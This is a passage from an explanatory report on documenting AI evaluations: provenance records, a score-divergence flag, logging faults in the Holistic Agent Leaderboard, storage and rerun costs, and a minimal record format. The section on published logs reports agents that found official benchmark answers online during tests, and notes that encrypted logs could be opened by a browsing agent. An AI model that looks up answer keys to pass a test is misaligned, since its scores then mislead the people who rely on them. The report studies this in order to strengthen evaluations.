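The new check covers more items but is easier to pass on some of them. Records used to have to state the temperature, but now any one of several decoding settings is enough. Records of tests scored from the model's probabilities no longer have to state a temperature or length limit. The fall to 78% therefore doesn't show that evaluators are disclosing more. To measure that, the coalition would have to apply one definition to both sets of records. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* still reports the older figure, that about 3% of scores have complete documentation.

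Neither definition requires the prompt, the model's exact version, the hosting company or the scoring rule, so a score could pass even if someone had accidentally deleted the line asking for a final letter from the prompt. The website's plain-language view can also mislead. In Reuel and colleagues' example, a reproducibility gap appears as a warning that nobody documented how the model was prompted. Under the paper's definition, the prompt could be fully documented and only the temperature missing.

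### Could the divergence flag catch known errors?

The comparability signal flags a group of scores when

(highest score − lowest score) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale) > 0.05.

For a percentage, that means a gap of more than five points. Applied to errors from earlier sections, with the two scores that people could have compared, it gives mixed results:

| Error | Scores | Gap in points | Flag |
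|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU scoring, LLaMA-65B | 63.6% and 48.8% | 14.8 | Yes |
| MMLU scoring, Falcon-40B | 55.8% and 52.7% | 3.1 | No |
| Open web and project history, Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% and 73.0% | 14.1 | Yes |
| Faulty hosting, gpt-oss-120b on AIME | 93.3% and 36.7% | 56.6 | Yes |
| Server fault in the chemistry example | 81.2% and 79.6% | 1.6 | No |
| DROP scoring or FrontierMath answer keys | Same error in every run | None | No |

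Training contamination belongs with the last row, because two labs testing the same contaminated model should get similar scores. METR's time horizons don't fit the formula, because a length of time has no natural upper limit.

The flag also needs two scores to compare. In the June data, only 1.8% of the pairs had more than one reporter. A single organisation's scores can trigger the flag if that organisation tried several setups. On the November site, 475 of 2,761 groups with different setups (17%) exceeded the threshold, as did 21% of the groups with several parties.

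The current formula makes some disagreements between laboratories harder to see. It defines a party by its relationship to the model, so all independent laboratories count as one party and the software averages their scores. Suppose a developer reports 71% and two independent laboratories report 60% and 80%. The independent average is 70%, so the gap between the parties is one percentage point. The separate check for different setups could catch the disagreement, but only if the records include how the setups differed.

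The threshold also ignores chance. If a model has a 75% probability of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is

√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / n).

This gives the following false-alarm rates:

| Questions | Standard deviation of the difference | Probability of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.2 points | About 65% |
| 198 | 4.4 points | About 25% |
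| 1,000 | 1.9 points | About 1% |

As with the chemistry score, these figures are upper limits. Even so, Epoch AI's averages of 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond would trigger the flag, although chance could explain the difference. The 3.1-point gap for Falcon-40B on MMLU does not trigger it, even though a gap that size is too large to be due to chance on such a large benchmark.

A better rule would compare the gap with the uncertainty of the two scores, for example by flagging differences greater than

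2 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE is each score's standard error. Every Eval Ever has a field for it. Where contributors leave that field empty but provide individual results, the software could calculate the uncertainty itself.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to record

Government guidance focuses more on the reasons for a test's design and on checking that it works. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026, advises independent evaluators to document what each benchmark claims to measure and how accurate that claim is. It recommends inspecting test questions by hand where possible. If evaluators adjust prompts or marking rules after seeing early results, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

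The network also advises evaluators to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample. This check could have revealed that the MATH-Hard parser rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. A completed Every Eval Ever record would not have revealed the error by itself, since its entries for the harness and version would have been accurate.

The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, the draft from the US standards institute, which it credits for three principles: comparability, resemblance to real use and control of costs. For comparability, evaluators should always grade models by the same rules, but may adapt prompts to each model if they want to know its best possible performance. Recording the prompts is then especially important, because readers can't assume that every model received the same ones.

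According to the network, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer could fill in every field of a shared record without demonstrating the first two.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra (2026), who also worked on Every Eval Ever, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, any hidden requirements in the tests, the steps taken to limit leakage and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also publish a score for that part.

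This proposal addresses a weakness of shared run records, which can correctly name the benchmark used even when its answers are wrong. OpenAI found that about 30% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken, but it published the result without labels for the individual tasks. Anyone with both those labels and the item-level results from Every Eval Ever could have recalculated a model's score on the sound tasks, but neither would have been enough alone.

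Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, but didn't describe how it built or checked the test. An audit trail would give readers some basis for judging such a result even if the questions remained private.

### Optional or mandatory fields

Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records because its developers want to include results that already exist. If it had required the basic reproducibility fields, only 1,763 of the 50,461 results in Reuel and colleagues' June analysis would have qualified. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their database would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model, assuming 1,000 short questions per benchmark and a judging model. Some of the original models are also no longer available.

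Reuel and colleagues add that evaluators have rarely adopted long forms and checklists, partly because of the work involved. Reuel's team prefers to publish what exists and show what is missing, without grades or pass marks. Every Eval Ever also keeps both of LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores, with the harness that produced each. Contributors can't delete or overwrite a record, and under the project's proposed procedure, a correction would be a new record linked to the old one.

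The argument for mandatory fields is that visible gaps may not be enough to change what developers report. In the comparison of 180 pairs, developers disclosed none of the basic settings, although they were best placed to know them, and outsiders often can't recover such details after a run. In the coalition's schema review, one contributor wants to require every record to state whether the model ran locally or through a hosted service, and to link to the weights if they are public.

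But making a field mandatory doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Version 0.2.2 requires the harness's name and version, and the review recommends showing contributors that they can enter "unknown" for both. The published formula for the reproducibility signal counts a field as disclosed if it is filled in, but doesn't specify whether "unknown" qualifies. If it does, a contributor could pass both harness checks without identifying the harness.

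The requirements could depend on how a record was made. A harness already has access to its own version number, the prompt and the reply limit, so the converters could block the export of any new run that lacks them. Scores copied from old papers could remain incomplete, with a clear label. The review includes a proposal for a required field showing how each record entered the database, and the software could use that field to select which rules apply.

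## What it costs to keep lineage records

Keeping lineage records takes computing, engineering and staff time, and publishing the records can expose test questions or private data. A computer can hash a file in a fraction of a second, but a person may need most of an hour to describe a model properly.

### Computing time

Provenance tools for scientific workflows usually slow a program by less than 2%. In a test described in *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (2019), a tool called ProvLake sent a message at the start and end of each batch of training data, about 15,000 messages per run. With the fastest settings, this added 8.6 seconds to 21.3 minutes of training, or 0.67%. That figure doesn't include the separate 24-core computer that received the messages, which is described in *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific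 Machine Learning*.

The percentage depends on how long each task lasts. *ProvLight* (2023) compared three tools on cloud servers, recording 100 attributes per task:

| Tool | 0.5-second tasks | 1-second tasks | 3.5-second tasks | 5-second tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProvLake | 1.71% | 0.92% | 0.34% | 0.26% |
| DfAnalyzer | 1.17% | 0.63% | 0.25% | 0.21% |
| ProvLight | 0.24% | 0.17% | 0.12% | 0.11% |

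ProvLake took roughly 9 to 13 milliseconds per task, regardless of the task's length. At 13 milliseconds per question, it would add 13 seconds to the chemistry run, which took two hours and twenty minutes. It would add an even smaller share of the running time for agents, whose tasks can last minutes or hours. Collecting details of the computer itself is also quick. In *Cloud Infrastructure Provenance Collection and Management to Reproduce Scientific Workflow Execution* (2018), it took about 0.04 seconds within a job, while the whole workflow took about 435 seconds.

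Very detailed records add much more overhead. *ProvQML* (2026) links each parameter of a model to the training data behind it at every step of training. In one small test, a single step produced 52,000 links, so 100 steps produced 5.2 million. The overhead reached a factor of four as the datasets grew. An evaluation rarely needs this much detail, because the score for one question depends on only a few things, such as the reply, the answer key and the scoring code.

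Proving that a run took place as described takes more computing than recording it. Trusted hardware adds a few percent of overhead, while zero-knowledge proofs can take days of computing.

### Building capture into a pipeline

*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes two ways to capture provenance. Adapters monitor services that a pipeline already uses, such as a database, a file system or MLflow, and require no changes to its code. Markers in the code itself, like those PROV-AGENT uses, take more work but capture finer detail. An adapter might record that a score was added to a database but not which rule extracted the answer.

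For agents, most of the work is making different systems produce comparable logs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project, tests agents on nine benchmarks with a shared harness. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before HAL and takes hours with it. A developer only has to give the agent one standard function, and the harness logs every model call.

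The HAL team had to build its own system for running hundreds of virtual machines, and fix bugs in the logging library and in the library that connects to different companies' models. When OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for two models, several scaffolds stopped working.

Automatic logs can also contain errors that go unnoticed. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that HAL's logs often recorded the same model call twice, once from a general library and once from the provider's software inside it. HAL added both entries together, so 70 of 134 runs showed exactly twice the true usage, while 46 were correct. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99, and either price would have looked reasonable.

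HAL's archived trajectories had a different fault. To grade an airline task, the benchmark replays the correct actions in the environment the agent used, and the environment added them to the agent's own list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. A reader could have credited the agent with work it never did. Labeling each action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's would prevent this.

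### Filling in forms by hand

Model cards and dataset cards, the standard documentation pages on Hugging Face, show how much documentation people write voluntarily. A model card describes a model's training, uses and limitations, and a dataset card gives similar information about a dataset.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 model repositories from October 2022 and found that only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found a similar pattern among 24,065 dataset repositories in 2023, where the 31% that had a dataset card with any content accounted for 95% of downloads.

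Even when a card exists, large parts of it are usually missing:

| Section of the model card | Share of 32,111 cards that include it |
|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% |
| Limitations | 17.4% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% |

The tools that trained the models appear to have generated 542 of the 639 environmental sections, so even this low rate depends mostly on automation. Among dataset cards, 86% of the 100 most downloaded included all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

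These rates depend on what the researchers counted. Liang and colleagues' larger study used keywords to find evaluation sections and reported a rate of 15.4%. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked for the evaluation metrics themselves and found them in over 90% of 100 model cards. It also covered different models at a later date.

For an experiment, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models, taking an average of 40 minutes for each. At that pace, documenting 240 evaluation runs by hand would take 160 hours, or four working weeks. Reuel and colleagues add that evaluators who fill in a new form often have to repeat what they have already written in model cards and system cards.

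Software can fill in a record from existing information, but it can't supply information that nobody wrote down. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated *AI bills of materials* (machine-readable lists of a model's components, data and licences) for 97,940 models. All the required fields were present, but the fields that describe the model were 19.5% complete on average. Training datasets appeared in 39% of the lists and hyperparameters, the settings used in training, in 25%.

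Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. A program that only checks for empty fields would have accepted the rest.

The generator probably causes some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any model, whereas *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found a section on intended use in more than half of 378 sampled model cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

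For lineage records, the lesson is to ask people only for what software can't know, such as why they excluded a question.

### Keeping old records usable

Records also need maintenance, because the software that reads them changes. τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, lets users re-score old trajectories with its current grading code. Liu tried this with several versions and found that the results could change unexpectedly.

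In the telecom tests, the re-scoring command checked for one specific agent name to decide how to rebuild the test environment. Four older files used a closely related name, so the command left out the simulated user's tools. It printed warnings about individual calls but still returned scores, which were 59 to 82 points too low. In the airline tests, a new release had changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. Re-scoring 800 old attempts under the new criteria changed 77 results, some to pass and others to fail.

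Storing trajectories is still useful despite both problems, but a laboratory should keep the original grading code with them and publish scores from both versions when it adopts new code. τ²-bench published both sets of scores after correcting its banking tests. The correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place on those tests to a tie for fifth. Its developers now also list version 2.0 results separately because they aren't comparable with earlier ones.

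Somebody also has to correct copies already in circulation. Liu reported the errors in HAL in September 2026, and its maintainers confirmed them and added warnings to the website within about five weeks. By early November they had not changed the archives or recalculated the costs. A person who downloaded the files earlier would not see the warnings, so Liu recommends putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside each archive.

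### What published logs can give away

A complete log of an evaluation usually contains the test questions and often the answers. If the lab publishes the log, developers may collect it as training data, and agents may find it on the web during a later test. Kapoor and colleagues report eight cases in which agents working on AssistantBench, a test of web research, found the official answers online, in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper.

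HAL encrypts its logs to keep the test questions out of ordinary web searches and automatic collections of training data. It has published 380 encrypted archives, along with a script that opens them with a fixed passphrase, so anyone who follows the instructions can still read the logs. The encryption therefore offers little protection against a person who wants the answers, or against an agent that can browse the web and run the script.

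Publishing only the hashes of files lets two laboratories confirm that they used the same answer key without making it public. But outsiders then can't check the key for wrong answers.

A hash can also reveal a short answer. Suppose a benchmark's owner publishes each question with a hash of the question and its answer. If the answer is A, B, C or D, anyone can compute all four hashes and see which one matches. The owner can prevent this by adding a long secret value before hashing, but then only people who know the value can check the hash. One hash of the whole answer key is safer, because 1,000 four-option questions have 4^1,000 possible answer keys, too many to try.

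Restricted access protects the contents best. Some of METR's tasks are private, so when it tests an open model it needs a hosting company that stores none of the data. This limits the choice of hosts and may leave METR's log as the only record of the run. If a question about the run comes up later, outsiders have to trust METR's reading of the log or ask for access.

Logs can also contain material unrelated to the test, because an agent's trajectory includes whatever the agent read, which might be a customer's emails, a password or a company's confidential instructions. The laboratory can delete those passages before publishing the log, but it may delete evidence too. For example, if it removed the whole prompt from the chemistry log, nobody could see that the line asking for a final letter was missing.

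Copyright can also limit what researchers publish. Pant, Newpane and colleagues trained and tested models on a dataset with no stated licence for *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026). They published the models' outputs but not the dataset's text. Readers can recalculate one of the measures, bits per byte, from the published numbers, but to recalculate the scores that compare outputs with reference answers, they would have to rebuild those answers from the original dataset.

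### What it costs to run an evaluation again

Without stored outputs, the laboratory has to repeat the evaluation to correct even a simple scoring error. Repeating a multiple-choice test may take little compute, but repeating an agent evaluation takes more because agents make many model calls per task.

One evaluation by METR involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day. But METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and with manual review the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

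HAL's first set of results covered 21,730 attempts at tasks and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. One evaluation averaged $13 on ScienceAgentBench, in which agents analyse scientific data, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, in which they use websites. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected the run to cost about $20,000.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a later total of about $46,000 for 242 evaluations on HAL, with a median of about $800 to test one agent on all the selected benchmarks. The double counting may have inflated both figures. Across the 133 runs that Liu could check, reported costs exceeded actual costs by 36.5%. If the whole $40,000 were overstated by the same percentage, the real cost would have been about $29,000.

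A new run doesn't always correct the error. HAL tested nine models on an airline benchmark with two scaffolds, one written for that benchmark and a general-purpose one called the Generalist. The grader started only when a conversation formally ended, and the Generalist often finished with a message that didn't trigger the ending. As a result, the grader ran in only 51% of the Generalist's conversations, compared with 98% of those with the specialised scaffold. HAL stored the ungraded conversations as failures. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than the specialised scaffold.

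Liu replayed the stored actions and graded the missing conversations without running any agent. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap closed. Running the agents again with the same software would have repeated the mistake.

Most of this gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because they pass as long as the database is unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%. Those extra passes are better evidence of skill, because each of the 23 conversations that produced them contained the required change.

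### Storing the outputs or paying for another run

HAL's totals make it possible to compare the cost of storage with the cost of a rerun. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. The other figures here are assumptions:

- A token takes up four bytes, so the text alone is 10 gigabytes (GB).
- Timestamps, repeated entries and other overhead make the logs ten times larger, or 100 GB.
- Storage costs $0.025 per GB per month, and the laboratory keeps the logs for three years.
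- Repeating all the runs costs $40,000, and fixing the scoring code takes equally long in either case.

Storing the logs then costs 100 × $0.025 × 36 = $90. This expense pays for itself if the chance of avoiding a full rerun is at least $90 / $40,000, or about 0.2%.

The result changes if the laboratory also keeps a full copy of each test environment after the agent has finished. At 1 GB per copy, the 21,730 attempts need far more space:

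| | Logs only | Logs and environments |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 GB | 21,830 GB |
| Cost for three years | $90 | About $19,600 |
| Chance of avoiding a rerun at which storage pays for itself | 0.2% | 49% |

The cost of storage alone makes it hard to justify keeping a full copy of every environment. A cheaper solution is to store the original image once and save only the files that each agent changed. For a coding task, those changes may fit in a patch of a few kilobytes.

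Some faults can't be corrected from logs. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, re-scoring alone could measure 5 of 15 recurring faults. If the same share applied here, keeping the logs would break even once the chance of any serious fault reached about 0.7%. Many benchmarks in this field have needed corrections, so the real chance is surely higher.

The example leaves out the cost of removing private data and controlling access, which could easily exceed $90. A laboratory can avoid most of that cost by keeping the logs internal, and still use them to correct its own scores.

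### A cheap minimum

The study of Romanized Nepali (Nepali written in the Latin alphabet) shows how much lineage a small team can record. Pant and colleagues trained their models on single graphics processors in sessions on Kaggle, an online platform. Their appendix gives shortened SHA-256 hashes for the data files and many of the scripts, package versions, and some start times. They write "not recorded" where they have no evidence.

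Those two words distinguish a known gap from an oversight. For example, the training software replaced the official model weights with its own compressed copies, and the team didn't record which versions the software loaded. Anyone who repeats the study and gets different results will know that the weights are a possible cause. The appendix also lists a training run that the team excluded because it became unstable, and gives two conflicting start times for one evaluation instead of choosing between them.

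The automatic part of the record failed in one place. One version of the evaluation script stored its own hash as "unknown" because of a faulty field. The team fixed this in a later version, but the earlier result files still lack the hash.

Saved outputs were more useful than hashes when something went wrong. For some untrained models, the evaluation script crashed during scoring because at least one reply was empty. The models had already finished answering, so the team scored the saved replies with a separate script. It tested that script on a run that had not crashed and got practically identical results. The outputs of one of the 20 evaluation runs are missing, so nobody can check that run this way.

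A minimum record for an AI evaluation could combine these practices with the checks that Liu proposes, each of which takes a few lines of code:

| Item | Work required | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Replies or trajectories, saved before scoring | One extra save per task | Re-scoring |
| Number of tasks attempted, graded and failed | A simple count | Noticing skipped grading and rejected requests |
| Hashes or commits of the harness, scoring code and answer key | Automatic | Finding what changed, and which other scores are affected |
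| Prompt, settings and network access as actually used | Automatic in most harnesses | Finding missing instructions, wrong limits and open web access |
| Dated model name, host and time of each request | Automatic if the provider supplies the name | Finding runs that overlap with a provider's faults |
| "Not recorded" for anything missing | A few words | Showing where uncertainty remains |

Saving replies and recording how many tasks were graded probably gives the most protection for the least work. The replies make many corrections possible, and the count can reveal a problem even when there is no earlier run to compare against. If HAL had printed "graded 51%" beside the Generalist's score, readers would have had an immediate reason to doubt it. Such counts are rare. Liu cites *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for publishing agents' trajectories, which found that none of 50 code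 repositories reported failed or skipped runs.

### Who pays and who benefits

The evaluator pays for storage, engineering and documentation, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Reuel and colleagues point out that when evaluators report badly, the regulators, companies and researchers who rely on the scores bear the consequences. This helps explain why so many fields stay empty, even those that would take seconds to fill in.

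Evaluators' own records also save them from paying for new runs, and good documentation may attract users. After Liang and colleagues added the 42 detailed model cards, weekly downloads of those models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. The study covered only the three weeks before the change and the three weeks after it, so the effect may not have lasted.

Publishing the records is a harder choice because it also lets outsiders find mistakes. Liu found the errors in HAL within a few days from its public files, and writes that the audit would have been impossible without those files. A leaderboard that published only its scores could have had the same errors without anyone noticing. Funders and conference organisers could reduce this disadvantage of publishing by requiring logs from everyone, and by paying for storage and for the staff who control access to private test questions.
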